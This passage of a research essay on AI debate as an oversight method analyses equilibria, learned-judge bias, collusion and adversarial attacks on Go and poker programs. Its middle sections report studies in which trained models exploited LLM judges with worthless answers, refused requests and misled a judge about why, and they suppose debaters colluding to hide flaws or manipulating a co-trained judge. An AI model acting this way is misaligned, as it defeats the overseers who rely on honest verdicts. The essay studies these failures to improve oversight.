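| **Libratus** | Won 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands against four top professionals, over 120,000 hands | Measurements of its methods in smaller poker games |
| **ReBeL** | Won 16.5 big blinds per 100 hands against one top professional, over 7,500 hands | A theorem that assumes accurate values, and measurements in small games |
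| **Obscuro** | Beat the top-ranked player 16–4 | Possible gains worth about half a pawn, counting only moves in its own search tree |
| **Ataraxos** | 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss against the most decorated player | The opponent knew it would not adapt and had 20 games to find a weakness |

The middle column is strong evidence of skill, but we can infer little from it about how much an opponent built to attack these programs could win. Older poker programs show that a skilled program can still be very easy to exploit. Moravčík and colleagues cite a simple attack that beat four of them, including leading entries from the 2016 computer poker competition, by more than 3,000 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The programs would have lost only a quarter as much by folding every hand. Versions of the same attack lost to DeepStack and ReBeL, which is encouraging, though a better attack might win.

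Search accounts for only part of Ataraxos's strength. It raised the program's Elo rating from 2095 to 2218, enough to win about two-thirds of games against the version without search. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty for straying from the trained network, the rating fell to 1733, far below the network's rating without search. The search had overfitted to quirks of the network, which it used to simulate both players. Some games don't seem to need search at all. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a network that trained with ordinary self-play for seven days on four GPUs and beat the two strongest human players of that real-time strategy game 189–67 and 32–18.

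### Is a public debate a game of perfect information?

A debate is a perfect-information game, like chess, if the debaters take turns, see every statement and know how a fixed judge will respond to any transcript. The transcript so far is the position. The verdict can be partly random, as long as both debaters know the odds. Private notes don't matter if the judge never sees them, because an optimal reply to a transcript guarantees the same result whatever the opponent has been thinking. Bob can therefore search from the current transcript without asking why Alice steered the debate there, so the problem in the coin game does not arise.

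The problem does arise if Alice knows something relevant to the verdict that Bob does not. Suppose she describes a document that Bob cannot read, and the judge will check it only if Bob challenges her. How often he should challenge depends on what else she could have argued, both when the document supports her and when it doesn't. If he assumes she is as truthful as usual, he may conclude challenging her is never worthwhile, and she can then lie without being checked. The problem also arises when debaters write simultaneously.

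Limited computing power can have a similar effect. In the earlier example of Bob's two large primes, the product determines its factors, so nothing is formally hidden, but in practice only Bob knows the factors.

### Searching over arguments

The simplest search over text is best-of-$N$ sampling. A model writes $N$ arguments, a judge or a model of a judge scores them, and the debater submits the highest-scoring one. If the model writes a certain winning argument once in 1,000 attempts, 100 samples have a 10% chance of including it, and a 95% chance requires about 3,000 samples.

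The scores can also mislead. Suppose 100 arguments would each win half the time, and the scoring errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest-scoring argument will then typically appear to have a 75% chance of winning. A larger sample makes this worse because the debater has more chances to find an argument that the scorer overrates.

Best-of-$N$ also doesn't account for the opponent's reply unless the scorer does. A debater could sample 32 continuations at each of four turns and work backward from the verdicts, but that requires more than a million verdicts, or about 2,000 with perfect pruning.

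*The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses an equilibrium solver to choose from a short list of candidate answers to a question. A generator is told to give either a correct or an incorrect answer and picks a candidate. A discriminator sees the candidate and guesses which instruction the generator received, and both win if the guess is right. They could also win with a private code in which wrong answers stand for right ones, so the solver keeps both players close to the language model's original judgments. Ranking answers by the resulting equilibrium let a model with 7 billion parameters outperform models with 65 billion and 540 billion on several benchmarks. This is evidence that the method makes a model's answers more consistent and accurate, but because the players cooperate, it doesn't test whether a solver can find arguments that withstand attack.

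Work by Ian Gemp and colleagues is closer to debate. In *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (2024), they treat written instructions to a model as strategies, and report that a model with a solver produced better text in three kinds of dialogue than the same kind of model without one.

### What a text debate lacks

A chess program can list every legal move. A poker program can represent all bets with a few sizes, with some loss of accuracy, because a bet of 101 is much like a bet of 100. Arguments are harder to represent this way because two that differ only by the word "not" can have opposite effects. Libratus's remedy for unlisted bets would help a little, since Alice could search for a reply to Bob's exact words after he makes an unexpected argument. But that search would come too late if one of her earlier statements had already left her without a good reply.

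Debaters also have no reliable way to estimate who is winning an unfinished debate. Obscuro could take its estimates from Stockfish, a strong program for ordinary chess. When Zhang and Sandholm replaced those estimates with a crude formula based on pieces and visible squares, the original program scored 82% against the altered one. Learning such estimates for debate would require many finished debates with trustworthy verdicts.

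Those verdicts take a long time to collect. Sokota and colleagues conclude that their methods suit problems with fast, accurate simulators, and theirs processes millions of Stratego moves per second. Ataraxos trained on 163 million finished games. A person who needed ten minutes to judge a debate would take about 3,100 years to judge that many, working nonstop. A model of the judge that took one second per debate would need about five years, which developers could shorten by dividing the work among many machines. The search would then find whatever arguments the model rates highly, including ones that exploit its mistakes.

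Search may still be useful for testing debaters. Buhl and colleagues suggest checking exploitability by training Bob against a frozen Alice. Bob could also sample thousands of replies to each of her arguments, which might uncover a winning reply that he would almost never write on his first attempt. If the real judge confirms that the reply wins, the developer has found a weakness in Alice's play, even if Bob's search was far from exhaustive.

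## What if the judge is learned or the game is not zero-sum?

The favorable results about debate assume that the judge gives the verdicts its designer intended and that one debater's gain is the other's loss. If the judge is biased, the game is still zero-sum, but it has a different equilibrium, and training approaches that one instead. If the game is not zero-sum, low regret no longer guarantees that training approaches a Nash equilibrium.

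### A small bias is enough

Suppose Alice and Bob can each argue honestly or obscurely. If they choose the same style, each wins half the time. If they choose different styles, the judge slightly favors the obscure debater, who wins with probability $1/2+\delta$. The table shows Alice's chance of winning.

| | Bob: honest | Bob: obscure |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: honest** | $1/2$ | $1/2-\delta$ |
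| **Alice: obscure** | $1/2+\delta$ | $1/2$ |

For any positive $\delta$, Alice wins more often by arguing obscurely, whatever Bob does, and the same is true for Bob. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to argue obscurely. Each still wins half the debates, as they would if both were honest, so the change isn't visible in their win rates.

More accurate training makes the debaters less honest here. With a $\delta$ of 0.01, a learning rate of 0.1 and equal starting weights, multiplicative weights almost eliminates honesty within 10,000 rounds. Crude training might leave the debaters honest, because arguing honestly is a 0.01-equilibrium. An exploitability test would not detect the problem, because debaters who argue obscurely have zero exploitability.

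### How far a learned judge can move the equilibrium

Let $J^*(z)$ be the probability that the intended judge picks Alice after reading transcript $z$, and $J(z)$ the probability that the learned judge does. Suppose these differ by at most $\tau$ on every transcript. For any pair of strategies, Alice's expected payoff $u$ under the learned judge is then within $\tau$ of her payoff $u^*$ under the intended one. If $(x,y)$ is an α-equilibrium under the learned judge and Alice switches to another strategy $x'$, then

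$$u^*(x',y)\le u(x',y)+\tau\le u(x,y)+\alpha+\tau\le u^*(x,y)+\alpha+2\tau .$$

The same holds for Bob, so $(x,y)$ is an $(\alpha+2\tau)$-equilibrium under the intended judge. If α is 0.01 and τ is 0.02, neither debater could gain more than 0.05.

That may still be too much. Suppose the intended judge would give honest arguments a three-point advantage over obscure ones, but the learned judge gives obscure arguments a one-point advantage. Both debaters always arguing obscurely, and never honestly, is then an exact equilibrium under the learned judge and a 0.03-equilibrium under the intended one. In the earlier example of prover-estimator debate, α had to be below about five millionths. Even with perfect training, the bound would meet that requirement only if the judge's errors stayed below about 2.4 millionths.

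### Why training finds the judge's errors

The bound requires the judge to be accurate on every transcript, but developers can usually measure only its average accuracy on a sample. Training shifts the debaters toward transcripts that the judge overrates.

Suppose one message in a million from the reference model contains a trick that always wins, while every other message wins half the time. Under the usual penalty for diverging from that model, the optimal policy makes the trick $e^{0.5/\beta}$ times as likely relative to other messages, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The trick appears in about 2% of messages when $\beta$ is 0.05, and in more than 99.99% when $\beta$ is 0.02. In the second case, a judge that was almost never wrong in testing would be wrong in nearly every debate.

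A model has to produce a trick before training can reinforce it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small language model on math problems, with another model's verdicts as its only reward. Some judges accept worthless answers, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". For each type of worthless answer, the researchers multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs in which the model learned to exploit the judge, it began with the type that had the highest product. The type the judge accepted most often came first in only six of them. In four further runs, the researchers blocked one type by rule, and the model exploited another.

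A more accurate judge was not always safer. One fine-tuned judge was 97.9% accurate on the model's ordinary answers, compared with 93.3% for the original judge it was fine-tuned from. But when trained on hard problems, the model learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone bracket as an answer on 63% of problems, and the original did so on 13%.

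Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a worthless answer may be the only one in its group to earn a reward. That is a bad sign for debate, which is meant for questions that are hard to judge. But Lyu and colleagues had planted the worthless answers in the model's earlier training data, because on its own the model produced them only 19 times in about 175,000 attempts. Without planting, they saw no exploitation within 300 training steps.

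Exploitation can also arise without planting. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a large model as the intended judge and trained smaller judges to imitate it. When they trained models against small judges that gave scores without reasoning first, the small judges' scores rose while the large judge's scores fell. Models trained against reasoning judges earned high scores from the large judge, but by refusing requests and misleading it about why. An 8-billion-parameter model that learned to do this also fooled GPT-4.1 and outranked much stronger models on a creative writing benchmark. After fine-tuning, the two kinds of small judge agreed with the large judge about equally well on a fixed test set, so that test did not predict their very different effects in training.

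A stronger judge may at least slow the process. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that, within a model family, training exploits weaker judges faster. It also describes an experiment by Zhou in which self-play raised a judge's pass rate on math problems while accuracy stayed flat. The errors carried over to judges from other model families, so a panel of different judges may offer less protection than it seems to.

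None of these experiments gave the model an opponent who could explain the trick to the judge. The main reason to hope that debate would do better is that it provides such an opponent, but the opponent helps only if the explanation changes the verdict. In the obscurity example, the explanation does not change the verdict enough, because $\delta$ already includes the effect of everything Bob says in reply.

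### How debate stops being zero-sum

Developers could keep retraining the judge on new transcripts to correct its errors, but then the judge becomes a third player. This is one of several ways in which a debate can become a general-sum game:

- **Shared rewards:** both debaters lose if the debate is inconclusive, or both gain if it is useful.
- **Separate penalties:** a debater loses reward for long or unclear messages, and the opponent gains nothing.
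- **A judge that trains alongside the debaters:** the judge has its own objective, such as agreeing with human labels.
- **Collusion:** two copies of a model both want something other than reward, such as keeping a flaw hidden.

Requiring three players' payoffs to sum to zero would not restore the guarantees. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player who makes no choices and whose payoff is the negative of the other two's total.

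Collusion is pointless in a two-player zero-sum game, since any agreement that helps one player hurts the other equally. It becomes a risk when the rewards don't cancel out or when the models care about something besides reward. A developer might look for an outcome that no group of players could improve on together, but some games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, have no such outcome. No learning rule can therefore always find one, as *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (2013) points out.

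In a general-sum debate, low external regret guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). In the earlier two-topic example, a CCE allowed both debaters to argue obscurely all the time.

### When every coarse correlated equilibrium is good

In some games, even the worst CCE is reasonably good. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, identified a condition that guarantees this. Let $W(s)$ measure how good an outcome $s$ is, and suppose that the players' payoffs never add up to more than $W(s)$. The game is $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth if, for every two outcomes $s$ and $s^*$,

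$$\sum_i u_i(s_i^*,s_{-i})\;\ge\;\lambda W(s^*)-\mu W(s).$$

The left side adds up what each player would earn by switching alone to their part of $s^*$. Now let $s^*$ be the best outcome and draw $s$ from a CCE. No player gains on average by committing to $s_i^*$, so

$$\mathbb E[W(s)]\ge\sum_i\mathbb E[u_i(s)]\ge\sum_i\mathbb E[u_i(s_i^*,s_{-i})]\ge\lambda W(s^*)-\mu\,\mathbb E[W(s)].$$

Rearranging shows that every CCE achieves at least a fraction $\lambda/(1+\mu)$ of the best possible outcome. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* explains that if the players have a little regret left, the guarantee weakens only in proportion to that regret.

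Suppose Alice and Bob each choose which parts of a report to check. Each earns 1 for every flaw they find, but they split the reward if both find the same flaw. Roughgarden shows that a class of games including this one is smooth with $\lambda=\mu=1$. So if the best division of labor would find 20 flaws, players with no external regret find at least 10 on average, even if their strategies never converge.

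The result is useful there because someone can confirm each flaw, so the players' total reward measures what the developer wants. If a learned judge rewards anything that sounds like a flaw, the total measures only how many objections the judge accepted.

The guarantee is empty for ordinary debate because ordinary debate is constant-sum. Anagnostides and Sandholm (2023), in *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria*, note that every outcome of a constant-sum game has the same total payoff, so every outcome counts as optimal. In a general-sum debate, the total can also be high even when honesty fails completely. The obscure debaters in the two-topic example earned 2 out of a possible 2.2, or 91% of the best total.

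Some games meet only a weaker condition, described in *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms* (2012). The guarantee then covers every correlated equilibrium but can fail for coarse correlated equilibria, so players need low swap regret for it to hold.

### How to exploit a learner

A player with low external regret can also be easy to exploit. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) gives an example, shown here with slightly simplified numbers and Alice's payoff first.

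| | Bob: left | Bob: middle | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice: top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Alice: bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

If Alice openly commits to a mixed strategy and Bob best-responds, she can earn at most 0. If she plays bottom more than half the time, Bob chooses middle and she loses 2.

Now suppose that Bob is a learner who always picks the option with the best record. Alice plays top for 500 rounds and then bottom for 500:

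1. In the first half, Bob plays left, whose record climbs to 50. Middle's record falls to −500, and right's stays at 0.
2. After 50 rounds of bottom, left's record is back to 0 and Bob switches to right.
3. Middle would now be Bob's best response, but its record doesn't recover until the very end. Bob therefore plays right for 450 rounds, and Alice earns 2 in each.

Alice averages 0.9 a round. Bob earns nothing overall, but no fixed option would have earned him more, so his external regret is zero. His swap regret is 0.45, because playing middle whenever he played right would have gained him 1 in each of 450 rounds.

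Essentially the same trick works against multiplicative weights and follow the perturbed leader, which also rely on each option's total record. It fails against a learner with low swap regret. Each option such a learner uses is close to a best response to Alice's average play in the rounds where the learner uses it, so she could do about as well by openly committing to that average. In constant-sum games, low external regret is enough to protect the learner, which is another advantage of keeping debate zero-sum.

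Debaters could use this kind of manipulation on a judge that trains alongside them. A debater might build the judge's trust in a certain style of argument and then exploit that trust. Ordinary training gives a debater little reason to plan this, because it rewards the debater for the verdict in each debate, not for influencing later versions of the judge. A model that understood its training and cared about later outcomes might do it anyway.

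### Learning rules that resist manipulation

Players with very many strategies need a more practical test than swap regret. In *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) proposed profile swap regret for the polytope games described earlier. They average the product of the two players' choices over all rounds, then split this average into pairs of fixed strategies. Profile swap regret is how much the learner would gain by best-responding within each pair, under the split that makes this gain smallest.

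They proved that a learner is safe from manipulation exactly when its profile swap regret vanishes. They also found an algorithm that achieves this in time polynomial in the size of the game, even though computing the profile swap regret of a given record is NP-hard. But a text debate has far too many dimensions for the algorithm. In the one-message debate, each player's mixed strategy alone has about $10^{4{,}699}$ dimensions.

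Several learners can be manipulated as a group even if each has low swap regret. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) designed rules that protect them jointly in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, but the rules require computing a Nash equilibrium in every round. They also proved that no polynomial-time rules can combine joint protection with low external regret in every game, unless fast randomized algorithms exist for all of PPAD. The difficulty arises because the learners randomize independently, so a developer who trains several judges against one debater could reduce the problem to a single learner by letting the judges share secret random numbers.

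### What pricing algorithms suggest about collusion

Economists have studied a similar risk in markets. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning algorithms can keep prices above the competitive level by punishing price cuts, although nobody programmed them to collude. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that language models also set high prices. Two copies of GPT-4, told to maximize long-run profit, set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Their instructions did not mention collusion, and they could communicate only through their prices.

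Both versions of the instructions led to prices above the competitive level, and one brought profits close to what a monopolist would earn. When the researchers replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the model set higher prices. A later experiment with GPT-5.2 gave similar results.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German gas stations in areas with two competitors, where profit margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software but not when only one did.

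The comparison with debate is limited because two firms can both profit from high prices, whereas debaters in a zero-sum game cannot both gain by colluding. The pricing models also had access to the last 100 periods, so they could reward and punish each other, while debaters usually start each debate with no memory of the last one. But removing memory might not be enough to prevent collusive outcomes. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that prices can rise without any threats because firms fit a wrong model of demand. Copies of one model may also be able to predict each other without any shared history.

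Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, argues that regulators should require low swap regret, because low external regret allows outcomes that are worse for consumers. Regulators can test for low swap regret by estimating it from market data, without seeing a firm's code. The number of rounds this test needs grows with the square of the number of possible prices, so it would be useless for debaters who choose among $10^{4{,}699}$ messages.

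### Should debate be zero-sum?

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski argued for non-zero-sum rewards. In a zero-sum debate, a debater who is being honest and losing might as well lie, because even a slim chance of winning is better than none. Under Demski's rules, the judge scores each turn. A debater earns 1 point for a rebuttal that seems decisive, the opponent loses 2, and conceding earns 0.

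Suppose a false rebuttal earns 1 point for convincing the judge for now, but incurs a penalty of 2 if the opponent later refutes it, which happens with probability $r$. It earns $1-2r$ on average, so conceding, which earns 0, is better if $r$ is above one half. If the penalty were 1, the false rebuttal would earn $1-r$ on average, which is positive whenever the debate might end before the opponent can answer.

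These rules would also let both debaters be honest. A developer with a reliable lie detector could then penalize every lie, whereas in standard debate one side often has to defend a false answer.

The same penalty can also discourage honest objections. Refuting a lie is worthwhile only if the liar's chance of winning the judge back is below one half. Each successful rebuttal also lowers the pair's combined score by one point, so two colluding debaters do best by never objecting. Honest debaters would also concede at once, since they would have nothing to refute. A developer who saw only short debates without objections could not tell whether the debaters were honest or colluding.

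Vojtech Kovarik had already warned against shared penalties. Suppose pointing out a flaw would raise Alice's chance of winning by five percentage points but has a 10% chance of confusing the judge. She should point out the flaw if confusion counts as a draw, but she may do better by keeping quiet if both debaters lose when the judge is confused.

Demski later conceded, after a discussion with Rohin Shah, that the essay gives little reason to prefer these rules. The rules were meant to handle a dishonest debater who can always find another convincing reply, but in that case the judge can't distinguish honest debates from dishonest ones under any scoring rule.

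The case for zero-sum rewards therefore seems stronger. Developers can still penalize bad behavior if they add the amount of each penalty to the opponent's reward. In the obscurity example, a penalty larger than $\delta$ makes honesty the better choice whatever the opponent does, and the rewards still sum to zero. But developers need a way to recognize obscure arguments, and if that detector is also a trained model, the debaters will learn which obscure arguments it misses.

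## How far from equilibrium are superhuman self-play agents?

Go and poker avoid both problems in the previous section, because the rules settle who wins and one player's gain is the other's loss. Programs trained largely by playing against themselves beat the best humans at both games. Their strength is good evidence of equilibrium play only if they are also hard to exploit, which researchers have tested by attacking them. KataGo, the strongest public Go program, lost almost every game to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

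### Attacking a frozen agent

Go is too large for researchers to compute exact best responses, so they train an attacker to get the lower bound described earlier. They freeze the agent, which makes the attacker's task an ordinary single-player learning problem.

If two Go players each take Black half the time, the game is symmetric, so its value is a 50% chance of winning. If an attacker wins 97% of games against an agent, the agent's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points, out of a maximum of 50. If the attacker wins 40%, we learn nothing about exploitability, because a copy of the agent would win 50%.

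An attack can fail because the attacker trained badly. In *Approximate exploitability*, Finbarr Timbers and colleagues trained attackers against two versions of AlphaZero that ran 800 simulations per move. The attackers won about 20% of games against one version and 40% against the other. When the researchers instead started an attacker against AlphaZero with one simulation per move and raised the number in steps to 800, they reported win rates of around 90%. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) read the same results as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% with 800 simulations, but on either reading the first attackers had missed a serious weakness.

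Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. In Leduc hold'em, the toy poker game, a player who always folds has an exploitability of 1, and a crude approximation of an equilibrium has an exploitability of 1.01. But the approximation was harder to exploit for the attacker that Timbers and colleagues trained.

### Poker programs that would lose less by folding

Local best response is the simple attack that beat four poker programs by more than three big blinds per hand. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) gave the attacker access to the program's strategy for every hand. After each of the program's bets, the attacker uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hand the program might hold. It then chooses the action that would earn the most if neither player bet again.

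The top three programs in the 2016 computer poker competition finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of each other in their direct matches. Lisý and Bowling attacked the second- and third-place programs, Slumbot and Act1. Slumbot lost 4.0 big blinds per hand and Act1 lost 3.3, whereas a player who folds every hand loses only 0.75. Slumbot lost more to the attack than Act1 did, even though it had beaten Act1 in the competition.

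How much an attacker wins depends heavily on how the researcher sets up the attack. With 56 bet sizes available from the start, the attacker won only 0.76 big blinds per hand from Slumbot, because it bet too much too early. When Lisý and Bowling made it wait until the third betting round to bet, it won 3.76. Timbers and colleagues replaced the poker-specific rules with a learned attacker, which found at least about 95% of the true exploitability of rough equilibrium strategies in several small games. But it won only 1.26 big blinds per hand from a reconstruction of Slumbot, about a third of what the simpler attack had won.

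A failed attack can make a program look close to optimal when it isn't, as one of Lisý and Bowling's tests shows. They attacked a program that distinguished every combination of cards but accounted for only two bet sizes. When the attacker used only those sizes, it lost 0.54 big blinds per hand, although an exact best response with the same options would have won 0.09. When it could use 56 sizes, it won 2.4 big blinds per hand.

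### How an opponent that loses to amateurs beat KataGo

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board and capture a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo learns by self-play and searches before each move, with the amount of search measured in visits.

Wang and colleagues let their attacker run KataGo's network on any position but gave it no access to the network's weights. The attacker learned only from its own moves in games against frozen versions of KataGo, starting with weak ones. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

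The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers then added a rule against premature passing, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games in a new test.

Another attacker, trained against the patched program, lures KataGo into building a group of stones that loops around and joins itself, then slowly surrounds the loop and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

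The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo is much stronger than any human. It won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move and 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million, which would take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, or 10% by a later estimate.

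The attacker is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs, but without further training it also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attacker's strategy from game records and, without computer assistance, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The same player also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the strategy against several more programs.

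### Three defenses

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with loops. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. A copy of KataGo would win slightly more, so this result alone isn't evidence that KataGo is exploitable. But the attacker relies on one trick and has little other skill, so a strong player who knew the trick could probably do better.

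*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses: KataGo's own extra training, nine alternating rounds of training attackers and defenders, and a different type of neural network. The last column below gives the attacker's training compute, including that of any earlier attacker it started from, as a share of the defender's.

| Defender | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's share of compute |
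|---|---|---|---|
| **Original KataGo, 2022** | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| **KataGo with extra training, December 2023** | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| **The same** | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| **KataGo with extra training, May 2024** | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| **The same** | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| **Nine rounds of attack and defense** | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| **The same** | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| **Vision transformer** | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

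Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo needs 64 visits to be superhuman, so every defender in the table except the transformer played well above that level.

The 91% result against the December 2023 network came from a new kind of attack. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating positions forbids the recapture. KataGo's developers added examples of this attack to its training too. The attacker that beat the May 2024 version used loops again, but larger and more oblong ones. Most of its training compute had gone into the earlier attacker it started from. The additional training took about 293 GPU-days, or 0.7% of the compute used to train KataGo by then.

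In the alternating rounds, each defender soon won more than 95% of games against the attacker it had trained on, and then usually lost to the next one. The attackers always used loops, but varied their size, location and contents. A human can handle all these variations in the same way, by capturing the attacker's stones inside the loop, but the defender apparently learned to handle each one separately. The defender also became weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the original KataGo when both had 4,096 visits.

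Tseng and colleagues used the transformer to test whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small local patches and might therefore misjudge large loops. The transformer lost to loops too, though the compute used for the attack was not small relative to the compute used to train the transformer, but only because that training took just 563 GPU-days. They now suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never need to learn how loops work.

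### What has happened since

The July 2026 match between KataGo and Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, provides little evidence about KataGo's exploitability. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin lost the first game and won the other two, the last by 11.5 points. But he started with a two-stone handicap worth about 17 points, and he tried to protect that lead with solid play. He also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not think on his time, as *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) describes. Even a perfect player might lose to him from that far behind, so KataGo's defeats don't establish that it made the kind of mistake that exploitability measures.

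In August 2026, former world champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can now beat the strongest Go programs by pretending to play badly, even after giving the program nine stones. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that Ke traced the method to weak programs trained to beat strong ones, which sounds very much like the work on KataGo. This is a player's account, not a controlled test, but it suggests that the weakness has outlasted several years of attempted repairs.

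KataGo's latest major release supports transformers, which should make it stronger for the same computing power. The experiment by Tseng and colleagues gives little reason to expect transformers to remove the weakness.

Researchers have also continued to develop the tests. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures what it calls practical exploitability by training a new attacker against a frozen agent until the attacker stops improving. Agents that had trained against opponents were mostly harder to exploit than one that had trained alone. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs less computation. It searches for situations an agent handles badly, without training an attacker, but such a situation adds to the agent's exploitability only if an opponent can bring it about.

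### Does strong play count for anything?

Beating every known player shows that an agent does well in the positions those players reach. Suppose a program plays perfectly except when it has to defend a loop, and loops come up in one ordinary game in 100,000. It could play thousands of tournament games without losing one because of a loop. But if an opponent can force a loop in almost every game, the program's exploitability is close to the maximum. KataGo had been public since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before they did.

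David Wu, KataGo's creator, has pointed out that such groups are normally very rare, as *Adversarial policies in Go* notes. That is a good reason not to worry for someone who uses KataGo to review their own games, but it is a much weaker defense in a contest, where the opponent has an incentive to steer the game toward those rare positions.

The attackers also had unusual access. They could query KataGo's network freely and play as many games as they liked against an opponent that never adapted. A program that kept learning during the attack, or limited how often anyone could query it, would be harder to beat. But attackers need this access only to discover the strategy. Once it was public, people used it to beat programs whose networks they had never queried.

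More search and training do help. Raising KataGo's search from 4,096 visits to ten million lowered the original attacker's win rate from 97% to 72%, and the two most heavily defended networks are harder to beat than the 2022 version at the same search settings. At 65,536 visits, the best attacker against the network from the nine rounds won only 42% of games, so that result gives no positive lower bound on exploitability. Wang and colleagues thought that much more adversarial training might eventually make attacks require too much compute to be practical. That hasn't happened yet, and attacking KataGo still takes far less compute than training it.

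The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asks whether KataGo has one or two bugs that developers could fix or an endless supply of them. The later experiments suggest something in between. Most new attacks were versions of the loop, so KataGo may be missing a single concept. But extra examples didn't teach it that concept, and researchers also found an unrelated weakness.

### What carries over to debate

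Debate with a fixed judge shares the features of Go that seem to have made KataGo exploitable. It is zero-sum, it has far too many positions to explore, and an opponent can steer it toward unusual ones. If the debaters are copies of one model, one could make a false argument with a simple refutation that neither has learned, much as KataGo overlooks a capture that an amateur would see. A human judge might notice the refutation, whereas a Go referee never intervenes, but this is less likely on questions the judge finds hard.

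Debate is harder to secure than Go for two reasons. Go's scoring is exact, so every attack on KataGo had to exploit the player, while a debater can also exploit a learned judge. A debater also has far more options, with $10^{4{,}699}$ possible messages in the earlier example compared with at most 362 moves per turn in Go, counting a pass.

Two other differences could help. KataGo learned from self-play alone, while a language model has read a lot of human argument and may already know refutations that self-play would never teach it. The attacker also needs more than 100 moves to surround KataGo's loop, and a four-message debate leaves much less room for a slow trap. But Tseng and colleagues note that language models also fail badly on inputs designed to mislead them. A short debate also gives an honest debater little time to recover from a mistake.

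The Go results also suggest how much compute an exploitability test for debaters might need. The original loop attacker trained for more than 500 GPU-days, over 2% of KataGo's training compute, before it learned to beat KataGo when KataGo used a moderate amount of search. A test that stopped at 1% of KataGo's training compute would probably have missed the weakness.

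## What has happened when debaters were trained?

In June 2026, Hannah Guan and Charles Hou published the first attempt to train language models on prover-estimator debate with reinforcement learning. Their paper, *When Debate Fails*, concludes that the agents either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or collapsed into uninformative equilibria. Its measurements suggest, more simply, that the prover hardly learned.

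### A prover that barely changed

Guan and Hou used QuALITY, the set of multiple-choice questions about long passages that Chen and colleagues used to test noisy debaters. Alice, the prover, and Bob, the estimator, both started as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters. Alice broke the claim that some answer was correct into subclaims, Bob gave each subclaim a probability, and Alice chose one to continue with. Larger models judged the last claim by majority vote. Training ran for up to 100 iterations. Bob was updated in every iteration and Alice in every fifth, so she was updated in at most 20.

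Bob's accuracy fluctuated around 60% without improving, and Alice's average reward was mostly negative. During training, her outputs barely moved further from the original model's. Guan and Hou say that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, but the 8-billion-parameter model took four days to complete 120 iterations, which gave Alice about 24 rounds of updates.

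The players were probably far from an equilibrium. In a sample transcript, Bob gave every subclaim a probability of about 50%, although he could read the passage. He would have scored much better if he had understood it.

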